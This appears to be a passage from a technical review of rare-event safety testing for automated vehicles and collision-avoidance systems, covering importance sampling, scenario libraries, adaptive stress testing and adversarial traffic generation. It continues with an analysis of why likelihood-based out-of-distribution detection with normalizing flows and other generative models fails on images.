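Importance sampling keeps the advantage of choosing dangerous scenarios and corrects for the choice afterwards. The tester draws scenarios from another density q(x), which favours dangerous ones. Multiplying and dividing by q inside the integral leaves its value unchanged:

P = ∫ 1{crash in x} · p(x) dx = ∫ 1{crash in x} · (p(x)/q(x)) · q(x) dx

The indicator 1{crash in x} is 1 if scenario x ends in a crash and 0 otherwise. The right-hand side is an average over scenarios drawn from q, so the tester can estimate it with

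P̂ = (1/N) Σ 1{crash in xᵢ} · p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

If q produces a scenario 1,000 times as often as real traffic does, each crash in it counts as a thousandth of a crash. This weight is a ratio of two densities, so it doesn't depend on the coordinates.

Suppose 1% of cut-ins are tight, one in 10,000 tight cut-ins ends in a crash, and other cut-ins never do. The overall crash probability is then one in a million per cut-in. A tester who simulates only tight cut-ins and multiplies their crash rate by 0.01 needs a million simulations to estimate this probability with 10% error, compared with 100 million when simulating all cut-ins.

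But suppose that one in a million of the other cut-ins also ends in a crash. The true probability is then about two in a million, and the tester will report half of it however long the simulation runs. The formula is valid only if q gives some probability to every scenario that can end in a crash. The results would not reveal the mistake, since all the simulated crashes would look consistent with each other. Arief, Cen and colleagues (2022) warn in *Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties* that rarity can cause dangerous underestimates that are extremely hard to detect.

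The ideal q contains only crashes and draws each in proportion to its natural density p(x). Every simulation would then have the same weight, P, so a single one would give the exact answer. Constructing this density requires already knowing P and all the crashes, but a good approximation puts most of the simulations where crashes are relatively likely to occur in traffic.

*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) applies this to a stream of simulated traffic. At each moment, the method identifies the vehicle that poses the main threat to the tested car and lets the others behave naturally. It draws the threatening vehicle's next action from a weighted average of two distributions, its natural behaviour and one that favours dangerous actions. Because the mixture includes natural behaviour, any action possible in the traffic model is still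 possible in the test.

### Measured speed-ups

Arief and colleagues simulate scenarios and train a neural network to separate the dangerous ones from the rest. An optimizer then finds the most likely points in the dangerous region, and the method draws new scenarios from bell curves centred on those points. It needed 43 times fewer samples than plain sampling to reach a 10% error, and more than 600 times fewer for a traffic-sign classifier with very rare errors.

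Kruse and colleagues reported less encouraging results in 2025. They trained normalizing flows on the outcomes of simulated trials with a mobile robot, a racing car that drifts round a corner, and an F-16 fighter with a system that pulls it out of a dive. They then searched each flow's Gaussian noise space for failures. For the F-16, the search took 400,000 samples, compared with 900,000 for the same algorithm without the flow.

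That is a reduction of more than half, but both estimates were poor. The search without the flow gave an estimate of practically zero for the failure probability, and the search with the flow gave one that was 61% too low. The error formula allows a comparison between the flow results and plain simulation.

| Task | Actual failure probability | Samples with the flow | Average error with the flow | Typical error of plain simulation with as many samples |
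|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot | 0.72% | 6,600 | +46% | 14% |
| Racing car | 0.62% | 39,900 | −4% | 6% |
| F-16 | 0.43% | 400,000 | −61% | 2% |

Plain simulation would have been much more accurate for two of the three tasks. The comparison is a little unfair, since sampling from the flow takes less computation than running a simulator. However, training the F-16 flow took a million simulated trials, enough to estimate the failure probability to within about 1.5%. Kruse and colleagues chose fairly common failures, which let them check their estimates against a reliable reference. The method could be more useful when the definition of failure changes often, because the same trained flow can be used for each new definition.

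The large F-16 error is probably related to failures that the search missed. Kruse and colleagues found that 58% of the real failures had a generated sample close by when the flow was used, but only 4% did without it. Missed failures make a system look safer than it is, so a reported reduction in samples means little unless the estimate's error is also reported.

### Scenario libraries

A car maker or regulator may want a fixed set of scenarios to use on many vehicles. Feng, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Scenario Library Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles, Part I*, choose them by multiplying two probabilities:

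V(x) = P(S | x) · P(x)

For a cut-in, the scenario x consists of the distance to the other car and the speed difference at the moment it changes lane. P(x) is the exposure, estimated from recordings of ordinary driving. P(S | x), the manoeuvre challenge, is the chance that a stand-in model of an automated vehicle has an accident in scenario x. Their product, V(x), is called criticality, and it takes frequency into account, unlike measures such as time to collision.

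Feng and colleagues object that most earlier methods overvalue worst cases. Their measure gives the common and rare scenarios in the table above equal priority, while a search for the worst case would pick the very rare one.

The product also makes a good density for importance sampling. If W is the sum of V(x) over all scenarios, the tester draws scenario x with probability V(x)/W. The weighted crash chance of the real vehicle in that scenario is then

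P(A | x) · P(x) / (V(x)/W) = W · P(A | x) / P(S | x)

where A is an accident of the real vehicle. If the stand-in model predicted the real vehicle perfectly, the result would be W in every scenario, which is exactly the accident rate. With a less accurate stand-in, the estimate varies more from test to test.

The library contains only scenarios with V(x) above a threshold, so tests drawn only from it could miss scenarios where the real vehicle fails but the stand-in does not. Feng and colleagues therefore occasionally sample scenarios from outside the library. But if these samples are rare, each accident among them gets a large weight, and a few accidents can dominate the estimate.

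### The most likely path to failure

Engineers who want to repair a system need examples of how it fails more than they need a failure rate. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, search for the most likely sequence of events that ends in a failure. They point out that a tester can almost always force a failure, for instance by having an oncoming car swerve into the lane at the last moment. They therefore look for the disturbances x₀, x₁, … that maximize

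∏ p(xₜ | sₜ), subject to the last state being a failure

where sₜ is the state of the simulation at step t. A disturbance is anything random in the environment, such as a gust of wind or a pilot's decision to turn. A reinforcement learning algorithm chooses the disturbances and receives log p(xₜ | sₜ) as a reward at each step. At the end it gets a bonus for a failure, or else a penalty equal to the distance by which the aircraft missed each other. The algorithm thus learns to cause failures and then to make them as likely as possible.

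Lee and colleagues used the method on prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft gets too close. They ran the search from 100 starting positions with two aircraft and found near mid-air collisions in 18. Plain simulation with the same computing time found none. In several failures, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds that a pilot takes to respond, so one began to climb from below the other.

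With three aircraft, the search found 25 failures from 100 starting positions. In some of these failures, all three received conflicting messages about which should climb and which should descend, and none gained any vertical separation. The developers already knew of this problem, and Lee and colleagues considered it important enough to fix even though it is very rare.

Lee and colleagues treated other failures differently. In some, an aircraft flying level suddenly accelerated towards another one just before they passed. ACAS X could guard against this by intervening earlier, but it would then raise more unnecessary alarms. The 2025 aviation review notes that such alarms can tire pilots and make them distrust the system. Lee and colleagues concluded that the designers should weigh the rarity of these manoeuvres against the harm from extra alarms, which made low likelihood a reason to leave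 a known failure alone.

Densities are a rough guide for such decisions because a linear change of units can reorder paths of different lengths, though it doesn't change the order of cut-ins that all have four parameters. Lee and colleagues report a density of 5.3 × 10⁻¹⁸ for a failure after 36 seconds and 6.5 × 10⁻¹⁷ for one after 48 seconds. Their simulation advances in one-second steps, so the longer path's density is a product with 12 more factors, and the size of each factor depends on the units. If one disturbance at each step is a turn rate, switching from degrees to radians multiplies each factor by about 57. Over the 12 extra steps, this raises the longer path's density relative to the shorter path's by a factor of about 10²¹.

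The density also leaves out how likely the starting position was. For one failure that affected ACAS X but not its predecessor, Lee and colleagues doubted whether aircraft could reach the starting position at all. Similarly, Deep-Flow scores a trajectory with the goal lane already given, so the score leaves out how likely that goal lane was.

The search also doesn't measure the total probability of failure. Thousands of slightly less likely paths could contribute more to that total than the single most likely one. There may also be a failure even if the search finds none. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* stresses that neither stress testing nor importance sampling can guarantee performance, because neither examines every possible case.

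### Traffic models that keep test scenes plausible

Car testers also use algorithms that steer other vehicles into the car under test. Yang, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *AuthSim* that many of the resulting crashes are contrived. Other vehicles ram the tested car from the side, or change lanes so close in front of it that no driver could avoid them. These crashes hardly ever occur in natural traffic, and most of the blame would fall on the other driver.

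Rempe, Philion and colleagues (2021), in *Generating Useful Accident-Prone Driving Scenarios via a Learned Traffic Prior*, use a generative model to discourage this. Their method, STRIVE, starts from eight seconds of recorded traffic and a variational autoencoder trained on such recordings. The autoencoder describes the future movement of each vehicle i by a hidden vector zᵢ. STRIVE adjusts these vectors until some vehicle hits the tested one, and adds a penalty for unlikely values:

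L_prior = −(1/N) Σ γᵢ log p(zᵢ | past, map)

In STRIVE, as in adaptive stress testing, high likelihood makes a scene more acceptable as a test. STRIVE then runs a further optimization to look for a path by which the tested car could have avoided the crash, and discards the scene if it finds none.

However, the weight γᵢ is close to zero for the attacker, the vehicle most likely to cause the crash. The penalty therefore acts mainly on the other vehicles, and the attacker is relatively free to behave in ways that are unlikely under the model. The training data contain no collisions, and Rempe and colleagues found that a strong penalty made collisions hard to produce.

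The attackers were still more natural than those of a simpler method, which changed one vehicle's acceleration without using the traffic model. Their average negative log-likelihood was 323, against 963 for the simpler method, and they accelerated about half as hard. With a rule-based driving program in the tested car, STRIVE caused collisions in 27.4% of the scenes, up from 1.2% in the original scenes. It found a way to avoid 86.8% of these collisions.

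*Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) addresses the lack of collisions in driving data. Its system, CrashSim, looks up records of real crashes that resemble the current scene and uses them to guide the simulated vehicles. Crash records are a sensible addition because a model fitted only to uneventful traffic is a poor basis for distinguishing plausible crashes from absurd ones.

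Rempe and colleagues also used their scenes to tune the driving program, and the results show why testers need to know the exposure. Tuning on a mixture of ordinary and difficult scenes cut the collision rate in difficult scenes from 68.6% to 51.4%, but raised it in ordinary ones from 4.6% to 6.0%. The change prevents more collisions than it causes only if difficult scenes make up more than about 7.5% of the total, and they are surely much rarer than that in real traffic. Rempe and colleagues avoided the problem by giving the program a separate set of parameters for dangerous situations, which lowered the rate in difficult scenes to 54.3% and left the ordinary rate at 4.6%.

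### Models in which high likelihood means high risk

Libraries, stress tests and traffic priors all use a density that represents natural behaviour. A generative model can also learn the density of dangerous scenarios, which changes what its scores mean. For example, *Learning to Collide* (Ding, Chen and colleagues, 2020) trains a scenario generator with a reward for bringing a cyclist close to the tested car and a bonus for a collision. After training, the generator assigns the highest probability to the most dangerous cyclist positions.

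Ding, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Multimodal Safety-Critical Scenarios Generation for Decision-Making Algorithms Evaluation*, do the same with normalizing flows. They describe a scenario by a cyclist's starting position and velocity, four numbers in all, and measure the risk r(x) by how close the cyclist comes to the car. One flow, q(x), learns how cyclists move in recordings from German intersections. A second flow, p(x), learns from simulated scenarios, each of which has the weight

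w(x) = r(x) + β·q(x)

where the constant β sets the importance of real-world frequency. The log-likelihood under the second flow rises roughly in a straight line with risk. Every scenario that they sampled from it ended in a collision, against 9% of scenarios chosen uniformly at random. The search took about 3,000 simulations, while a grid over the four numbers would have taken 100 million.

So a cyclist who appears right in front of a turning car would have a low likelihood under the first flow and a high one under the second. Someone who didn't know which flow produced the score couldn't tell whether a high value meant "ordinary" or "dangerous". Deep-Flow's score is in between, since it comes from recorded driving with extra weight on sharp manoeuvres.

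The weight in this method adds danger and frequency, whereas expected risk multiplies them. A very dangerous scenario that never occurs in traffic has q(x) = 0 but still keeps its full weight r(x). This is hard to reconcile with the researchers' own argument that it is meaningless for a robot to pass a test "for a scenario that will never happen in practice". In their experiment, adding the frequency term did remove cyclists riding against traffic. But q(x) is a density, so its size depends on the units, and the same β would have a different effect if the speeds were in kilometres per hour.

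### Foreseeable and unknown scenarios in the standards

The international standards for automated driving also treat exposure and danger separately. ISO 21448 deals with hazards that arise even though nothing has broken, for example when a camera works as designed but the software mistakes a shadow for an obstacle. It sorts scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. Developers must show that the risk from known hazardous scenarios is acceptable, search for unknown ones, and argue that the risk from those still undiscovered is low enough.

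A likelihood doesn't place a scenario in either of these categories. Wrong-way drivers are rare, but every safety engineer knows about them. A pattern of shadows that confuses a camera may occur every sunny afternoon without anyone noticing the problem.

ISO 34502 sets out how to build and select test scenarios, and concentrates on critical ones that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable. UN Regulation 157 likewise requires that automated lane keeping systems not cause any collision that is reasonably foreseeable and preventable.

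Whether a collision counts as "foreseeable" depends partly on exposure. De Gelder and Op den Camp quantified this by looking for a range of cut-ins wide enough that a vehicle would meet one outside it only 0.1 times per hour. Under such a rule, a manufacturer may not have to handle a collision if its probability is low enough. The threshold matters because, at this rate, a fleet of 1,000 cars would meet 100 cut-ins outside the range every hour.

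"Preventable" needs a measure of danger. Regulation 157 requires the system to avoid a slower car that cuts in at a steady speed, after at least 0.72 seconds of visible sideways movement, if the time to collision in seconds is more than

v/(2 · 6) + 0.35

where v is the closing speed in metres per second. The first term corresponds to braking at 6 metres per second squared, and the second allows 0.35 seconds before the brakes act. At a closing speed of 10 metres per second, the limit is 1.18 seconds, or a gap of 11.8 metres. Yang and colleagues use a similar calculation for the zone in which a crash is inevitable even if the car brakes at once. Neither calculation refers to how often such cut-ins occur.

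### Hazards that nobody has modelled

Expected risk includes only the scenarios to which the model assigns some probability, and only the harm that the simulator can reproduce. If the traffic model contains no mattresses falling off lorries, p(x) is zero for every scenario with one. Importance sampling can't correct this, because the weight p(x)/q(x) is also zero. An assessor could report a tiny crash rate with a narrow margin of error and miss the hazard that causes most of the crashes.

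Liu and colleagues respond that assessors shouldn't rely on a list of known scenarios. The first part of their assessment resembles a driving test and checks basic skills such as following another car or coping with a cut-in. In the second part, the car drives through simulated traffic in which dangerous behaviour is more common than in reality, and importance sampling corrects the crash rate for the difference. They expect this to reveal "unknown unsafe" events, since situations can develop that nobody listed in advance.

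This works for new combinations of familiar elements, such as a cut-in that forces the car to brake while another driver is following too closely. It can't produce a kind of object or behaviour that the simulator lacks. Liu and colleagues also assess only the car's decisions when its hardware and software work as intended, so they leave cases where the camera misreads the scene to other tests.

Arief and colleagues compare their method with more cautious variants, which deliberately draw the dangerous region too large and so compute an upper limit on the failure probability. They describe the upper limit as a hedge against risk that nobody can measure. It protects against dangerous scenarios that the first batch of simulations missed, but it still takes the density p(x) as given, and that density gives the mattress no probability.

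The remaining evidence has to come from road tests, which Feng and colleagues call irreplaceable before deployment, even with a good scenario library. Road driving can put a fairly loose limit on the unmodelled risk. If a fleet covers N kilometres without a crash of any unmodelled kind, the rate of such crashes is below about 3/N per kilometre with 95% confidence. After 10 million kilometres, the limit is about 30 crashes per 100 million kilometres, which is more than the 20.5 from all three scenarios in the table. Lowering the limit to a tenth of the table's total would take about 150 million kilometres without such a crash, and a major software change could mean starting the count again.

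## Does a poorly fitted model cause the failures, or the density itself?

If poor fit causes likelihood reversal, engineers can wait for better models to make low likelihood a reliable sign of unfamiliar data. But if even a perfect model of CIFAR-10 photographs would assign higher likelihood to house numbers than to the photographs, better models won't help and might make detection worse. The dispute is hard to settle because nobody knows the true density of photographs.

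### Entropy and average scores

Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, trace the reversal to the entropy of the data. Call the familiar distribution P, the unfamiliar one Q and the fitted model P_θ, with densities p, q and p_θ. The entropy H(Q) is the average of −log q(x) over inputs from Q, and it is low when they crowd into a small volume. The divergence KL(Q‖P_θ) is the average of log q(x) − log p_θ(x) over the same inputs, and it is zero only if the model matches Q. Adding the two averages cancels log q(x), so the average score of unfamiliar data is

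E_Q[log p_θ(x)] = −KL(Q‖P_θ) − H(Q)

The same equation holds for familiar data with P in place of Q. Subtracting one from the other gives the expected likelihood gap:

E_P[log p_θ(x)] − E_Q[log p_θ(x)] = KL(Q‖P_θ) − KL(P‖P_θ) + H(Q) − H(P)

For the detector to work, this gap must be positive. Training pushes KL(P‖P_θ) towards zero, which helps, but it cannot change the two entropies, which depend only on the data. If the unfamiliar data have a much lower entropy than the familiar data, the gap can be negative even for a perfect model.

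Suppose the familiar data follow a standard Gaussian, the model is perfect, and the unfamiliar data follow a Gaussian with the same centre and half the standard deviation. In each dimension, KL(P‖P_θ) is 0, KL(Q‖P_θ) is 0.318 nats, and the entropy difference is −ln 2, or −0.693 nats. The gap is therefore −0.375 nats per dimension, meaning that the unfamiliar data score higher. In 3,072 dimensions, the size of a small colour image, they score 1,152 nats higher, about half the margin by which house numbers outscored photographs in the 2018 measurements by Nalisnick and colleagues.

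A higher average doesn't guarantee that most individual inputs score higher, so Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem use Chebyshev's inequality to bound how often they do. If unfamiliar inputs score higher by μ on average, and the difference between one unfamiliar and one familiar score has variance σ², the unfamiliar input scores higher with a probability of at least 1 − σ²/μ². In the Gaussian example, σ² is 1,632, so the unfamiliar input scores higher at least 99.8% of the time. The reversal also occurs with few dimensions. The same perfect model would have an AUROC of 0.104 with four dimensions, the number used to describe a cut-in, and 0.012 with Deep-Flow's twelve.

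The 2018 measurements also allow a rough split of the reversal in real images into divergence and entropy. If the model trained on house numbers fitted well, their entropy is about 2.06 bits per dimension, the average code length under that model. Their average code length under the photograph model was 2.39, so their divergence from that model is about 0.33. Photographs averaged about 3.46 under the same model, so their entropy is at most about that. The gap in code length between house numbers and photographs under the photograph model is therefore 0.33 + 2.06 − 3.46, or −1.07 bits per dimension. The divergence makes house numbers less likely relative to photographs, but it is less than a quarter of the size of the entropy difference, which has the opposite effect.

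This split assumes that both models fit well, which is the point in dispute. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem ran no experiments of their own. They wanted to compare the two kinds of term, but entropy is very hard to estimate in thousands of dimensions.

### High density without samples

A model trained on photographs gives images of house numbers a higher density than photographs, yet it never generates them. Nalisnick and colleagues proposed in 2019 that house numbers lie outside the model's typical set, the region where nearly all its samples fall. The centre of a high-dimensional Gaussian is also outside the typical set, since the density is highest there but almost no samples fall nearby. On this account the density may be correct, and the mistake is to treat any input above a density threshold as normal.

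Wang, Dai and colleagues (2020) support this account in *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* by showing that the reversal can occur without a deep network. They fitted a multivariate Gaussian, which records only the average of each pixel value and the covariance of each pair, to CIFAR-10. Using its likelihoods to detect house numbers gave an AUROC of 0.02, and a Gaussian fitted to faces gave 0.03.

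The experiment is weaker evidence against poor fit, because a Gaussian is a very poor model of photographs. However, its ranking of images depends only on averages and covariances, which it can get right. The AUROC of 0.02 means that house numbers are nearly always closer to the average photograph than photographs are, when distance is scaled by the variation among photographs. This is a property of the two sets of images and doesn't depend on which model is fitted later.

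Kamkari and colleagues attribute the missing samples to low intrinsic dimension. A region one unit wide in 100 directions and 0.01 units wide in the other 2,972 has a volume of 10⁻⁵⁹⁴⁴, so even a density of 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ would give it a total probability of only 10⁻⁹⁴⁴. Data confined to such a region also have very low entropy, so this explanation agrees with the entropy account. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and the Likelihood Paradox*, Layer 6 AI's summary of the work, describes it as complementary to earlier work, because it explains why the model never produces unfamiliar data, while earlier work explained why such data get a high likelihood. It remains an open question whether the true density of photographs is also high in those thin regions.

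### What flows learn from pixels

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, looked inside the models. They studied RealNVP and Glow, two flows that consist of coupling layers. Each layer splits the image into two sets of values, leaves the first set x_a alone, and changes the second set x_b:

y_b = (x_b + t(x_a)) · exp(s(x_a))

A neural network computes the shift t and the scale s from x_a. The layer adds the sum of the values of s to the log-likelihood, so larger scales raise the score. But they also magnify what remains of x_b after the shift, which pushes the noise away from the centre of the Gaussian and lowers the score. The score is therefore highest when t cancels x_b almost exactly, because large scales then have little to magnify. This means an image gets a high score if the network can predict its hidden pixels (x_b)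 from the visible ones (x_a).

In the usual design, hidden and visible pixels alternate in a checkerboard pattern. The network can then predict the hidden pixels well by copying colours from their visible neighbours, which works for nearly any smooth image. House numbers and handwritten digits have large patches of one colour, so they are even easier to predict than the training images.

Kirichenko and colleagues then hid the whole top or bottom half of the image, so that neighbouring pixels were little help in predicting it. A flow trained only on clothing still reconstructed the hidden half of a handwritten digit. An earlier layer had encoded information about one half of the image in the other half, and a later layer decoded it. The flow had learned a general way of passing image content between its layers, which works as well for digits as for clothing.

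To test this explanation, they added a narrow bottleneck to the network inside each coupling layer, which limits how much it can copy. The model of clothing then gave digits lower likelihoods than clothing. For the model of faces, the gap narrowed, but house numbers still got slightly higher likelihoods than faces. This is some of the best causal evidence in the debate, because the researchers changed the suspected cause and the likelihoods changed.

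They also trained a flow on 1,792 features that an image classifier extracted from each photograph, instead of on the pixels. The AUROC for CIFAR-10 against house numbers rose from 0.06 to 0.73. The 1,792 features are more than half as many numbers as an image contains, so the number of dimensions alone can't explain the failure on pixels. Flows also ranked the data correctly on two particle-physics datasets with 15 and 50 measurements per event, where AUROCs ranged from 0.71 to 0.88. A table of scenario parameters resembles these measurements more than it resembles an image, so traffic models may well not have this problem.

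Coupling layers can't be the whole cause, since autoregressive models and the plain Gaussian of Wang and colleagues have none and still show the reversal. A broader version of the explanation is still possible, because those models also exploit correlations between nearby pixels, but it makes some of the same predictions as the entropy account. For example, the reversal disappeared when Kim and Yoon added faint noise to images of house numbers. The noise raised the entropy of the images and also made each pixel harder to predict from its neighbours, so the result fits both explanations.

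### A single peak for clustered data

A flow starts from a Gaussian, which has one peak, while real data often form separate clusters. A continuous invertible function can't split the Gaussian, so the model leaves a bridge of density between the clusters. *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Batch Normalization* (Song, Song and Ermon, 2019) gives a one-dimensional version in which the best-fitting Gaussian has a standard deviation of about 1 and peaks at zero, where the real data hardly ever fall.

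Kamoi and Kobayashi (2019), in *Likelihood Assignment for Out-of-Distribution Inputs in Deep Generative Models*, trained a small flow on two separate clusters of points in a plane. Points in the empty space between the clusters had an average log-likelihood of −4.87, not far below the −3.25 for points from the clusters. When they gave the flow a starting distribution with two peaks, the average for the empty space fell to −40.11.

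This is a clear case of poor fit, and a better starting distribution repairs it. Poor fit explains less about the failures on images. Kamoi and Kobayashi also trained models with a single peak on just one kind of clothing, either trousers or sneakers, which should have left no separate clusters to join. The reversal still occurred with handwritten digits.

### Whether the two kinds of data overlap

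Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, blame estimation error for the failures and reject the typical-set account. Their argument depends on the support of a distribution, which is the set of inputs it can produce. They think it reasonable that CIFAR-10 and the house numbers have separate supports, because nobody would expect to draw a house number from the CIFAR-10 distribution even with infinitely many samples. If so, the correct density of a house number is zero, a perfect model would detect every one, and a model that gives them a high density is wrong. A density of zero also stays zero in any coordinates, so Le Lan and Dinh's objection doesn't apply here.

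The typical-set account requires the supports of the two image distributions to overlap. No method could then separate the two kinds of image perfectly, which is the first of two consequences that Zhang and colleagues find implausible. But this is a weak reason to reject overlap, because the unavoidable errors could be as rare as one in a billion.

The second consequence is that a poorly fitted model can detect outliers better than a perfect one. They took a published Glow model of CIFAR-10 and treated it as the true source of the data, so its density was exact by construction. They then briefly trained a smaller Glow on 40,000 images drawn from it. The smaller model fitted worse, at 3.67 bits per dimension against 3.45 for the source, but it detected faces with an AUROC of 0.98, compared with 0.96 for the source.

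They also argue that the typical set is an arbitrary choice. For 100 tosses of a coin that lands heads 75% of the time, the typical set contains the sequences with about 75 heads. It leaves out the sequence of 100 heads, although that sequence is about 850 billion times as likely as any particular sequence with 75. Replacing one of the typical sequences with the 100 heads would keep the set the same size and raise its probability, so the set's small size and high probability can't justify leaving out the 100 heads. Anyone who saw 100 heads would still suspect a different coin, but that suspicion relies on an assumption about the unfamiliar data, namely that a two-headed coin could plausibly have produced it.

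Later papers describe the work of Zhang and colleagues inconsistently. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem cite it for the view that poor fit is the most likely cause of the failures. Kim and Yoon cite it as a demonstration that paradoxical likelihoods can arise even with a perfect model. Zhang and colleagues do show this, but only for distributions that overlap, and they argue that the familiar image pairs probably don't. Kim and Yoon omit the overlap condition, which gives readers nearly the opposite of the paper's conclusion.

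### How small an error is enough

A model can fit almost perfectly and still assign higher likelihood to unfamiliar data than to familiar data. Zhang and colleagues imagine a million equally likely familiar items and 10,000 items that can never occur. If a model gives 1% of its probability to the impossible items, spread evenly, each has a probability of one in a million, slightly more than the 0.99 in a million left for each familiar item. The average log-likelihood of familiar data falls by only 0.01 nats. With 100 impossible items, moving 0.01% of the probability is enough to rank them higher, and the average falls by only 0.0001 nats.

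For images, the necessary error is far smaller. In the 2018 measurements, the entropies of photographs and house numbers differ by about 1.4 bits per dimension, or 4,300 bits per image, so house numbers occupy roughly 10⁻¹²⁹⁵ of the volume that photographs occupy. If a model of photographs puts more than about that fraction of its probability on house numbers and spreads it evenly over them, it will give each one a higher density than a photograph, and no test on held-out photographs could detect an error that small.

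Data therefore cannot settle part of this dispute. Suppose that house numbers have a total probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ under the distribution of photographs in one world, and zero in another. Any training set people could collect would look the same in both worlds, so a model trained on it has to assign house numbers the same density in both. But the correct density of a house number is about 10²⁹⁵ times that of a photograph in the first world, which makes the reversal correct, and zero in the second, which makes it an error.

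Kirichenko and colleagues prove that for any bounded density and any finite training set, another density exists that has the same values at every training point and arbitrarily high values at any finite set of other points. Maximum likelihood gives no reason to prefer one to the other. The density a model assigns to points outside the training set must therefore come from the design of the network and the method of training.

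Zhang and colleagues show that two models can fit the training domain almost equally well but differ greatly in how well they detect outliers. They trained PixelCNN++, an autoregressive image model, on images of clothing in two ways. With ordinary training, its AUROC for distinguishing clothing from handwritten digits was 0.097. When they also trained it to lower the likelihood of digits, the AUROC rose to 1.000. The average log-likelihood of held-out clothing was −1,550 for the first model and −1,562 for the second, a difference of less than 1%, so choosing between them by fit would select the model that failed to detect digits.

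Kirichenko and colleagues did something similar with RealNVP, training it to separate photographs from images of house numbers. It learned to do so very well, but faces still scored about the same as photographs. The extra training corrected the ranking only for the unfamiliar images that the researchers supplied.

Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem concede that poor fit may be part of the cause. If the supports were separate and the model perfect, KL(Q‖P_θ) would be infinite and unfamiliar data would have an average log-likelihood of minus infinity, which nobody observes. But a flow that starts from a Gaussian gives every possible image some positive density, so it could never produce these infinite values, however well it fitted. The true density of the unfamiliar data matters more here than whether the supports overlap.

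Many traffic hazards almost certainly overlap with ordinary traffic. A cut-in at two metres comes from the same traffic as other cut-ins, so its density under a correct model is low but positive. Zhang and colleagues' argument for a perfect detector applies to inputs that ordinary traffic can't produce, such as some sensor faults, and not to the rare but possible manoeuvres that safety testers mostly look for.

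### Better fit, worse detection

Li and colleagues tested whether models that fit familiar data better are also better at detecting unfamiliar kinds of object. They fitted a mixture of Gaussians, with one cluster for each class, to features that an image classifier extracted from ImageNet photographs. They then gradually replaced the measured covariance with the identity matrix, which treats all features as independent and equally variable. As they did so, detection of unfamiliar kinds of object steadily improved, even though the fit to familiar photographs steadily worsened.

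They also trained RealNVP flows of several sizes on faces and tested them on CIFAR-10. The models that fitted worst detected poorly. Detection improved at first as the fit improved, but then declined. A modern diffusion model trained on ImageNet did reasonably well at detecting photographs of plants and animals from iNaturalist, but failed badly on close-ups of textures. When the researchers added noise to these textures, the model often reconstructed them accurately, although it had never trained on them. That fits the explanation that image models learn general visual patterns. The score in this test only approximated a bound, so it is weaker evidence about the model's exact density.

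These results show that a better fit doesn't reliably mean better detection among the models people use. They don't show how a perfect model would perform, since even the best of those Gaussian mixtures describes the features only crudely. The two kinds of photograph also seem to overlap in this space. Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on features of both kinds, an advantage no real detector has, and its AUROC was still below 0.95 even with features from the largest network they tried.

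In their simplest example, familiar data follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and unfamiliar data follow one with mean 2 and the same standard deviation. The model is a Gaussian with standard deviation 1 and an adjustable mean μ. The best fit to the familiar data is μ = 0, which gives an AUROC of 0.855. Moving μ to −1 worsens the fit by 0.5 nats but raises the AUROC to 0.919. As μ goes to minus infinity, the model's divergence from the familiar data grows without bound, while the AUROC approaches its maximum of 0.921.

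The wrong model does better because it ranks higher values as more unfamiliar, which is correct if the unfamiliar data lie at 2. If they lie at −2, the AUROC is 0.5 for the model with μ = −1 and 0.079 for the limiting model. The correct model has an AUROC of 0.855 in both cases. Deliberately fitting a model badly therefore relies on a guess about where the unfamiliar data will be, much as choosing a background model does.

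### What better fitting could fix

Better fitting could remove density from places where data can't occur, such as the empty space between two clusters. It should do this fairly reliably when there are few dimensions and plenty of data, but progress on images has been slow. RealNVP's AUROC for distinguishing CIFAR-10 images from house numbers was 0.06 in 2020, and the much newer flow that Bomatter and colleagues trained in 2026 reached only 0.105. Larger gains have come from training on features or on examples of unfamiliar data, which both add information that the familiar images don't contain.

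A better fit cannot help a model detect a fault where the true density is high. A speed sensor that freezes and repeats its last reading produces a perfectly steady trajectory. This looks like ordinary cruising, one of the most likely manoeuvres, so an accurate model should give it a high likelihood.

Some unfamiliar data also have the same distribution of likelihoods as familiar data. Zhang and colleagues construct an example by taking points from a two-dimensional Gaussian and reflecting half of them, so that they fill only two of the four quadrants. Each reflected point has the same density under the Gaussian as before, so likelihood gives an AUROC of 0.5 even with a perfect model. In traffic, the same would happen if cut-ins from the left and right were equally common and otherwise alike, and a faulty camera recorded only those from the left. Zhang and colleagues prove more generally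 that for every score, there is an unfamiliar distribution that it detects no better than guessing.

### An experiment with a known density

If researchers knew the true density, they could test whether poor fit or the density itself causes the failures. Wang and colleagues came close to this by training a variational autoencoder on CIFAR-10, treating it as the true source, and drawing 80,000 images from it. They then used those images to train PixelCNN++ and an energy-based model, which learns relative densities without making them add up to 1. To make unfamiliar images, they set half of the autoencoder's hidden variables to zero, their most likely value.

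The source gave these images a higher likelihood than its ordinary ones, so the reversal was correct in this case. PixelCNN++ and the energy-based model also ranked them higher, but the energy-based model separated the two groups less clearly. Earlier papers had reported that energy-based models give unfamiliar images a lower likelihood, which seemed to be an advantage. In this experiment the smaller gap was an error, so a model that shows no reversal does not necessarily fit well. However, the autoencoder provides only lower bounds on its likelihoods, and the researchers tested only one sample size.

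A more decisive version would use two flows as sources, since flows give exact densities. One would be an ordinary flow trained on photographs, which assigns too high a density to images of house numbers. The other would be trained to assign those images a low density, as Kirichenko and colleagues did. The experimenter would check that the two flows generate similar-looking photographs, draw increasingly large samples from each, and train a new model on each sample by maximum likelihood alone.

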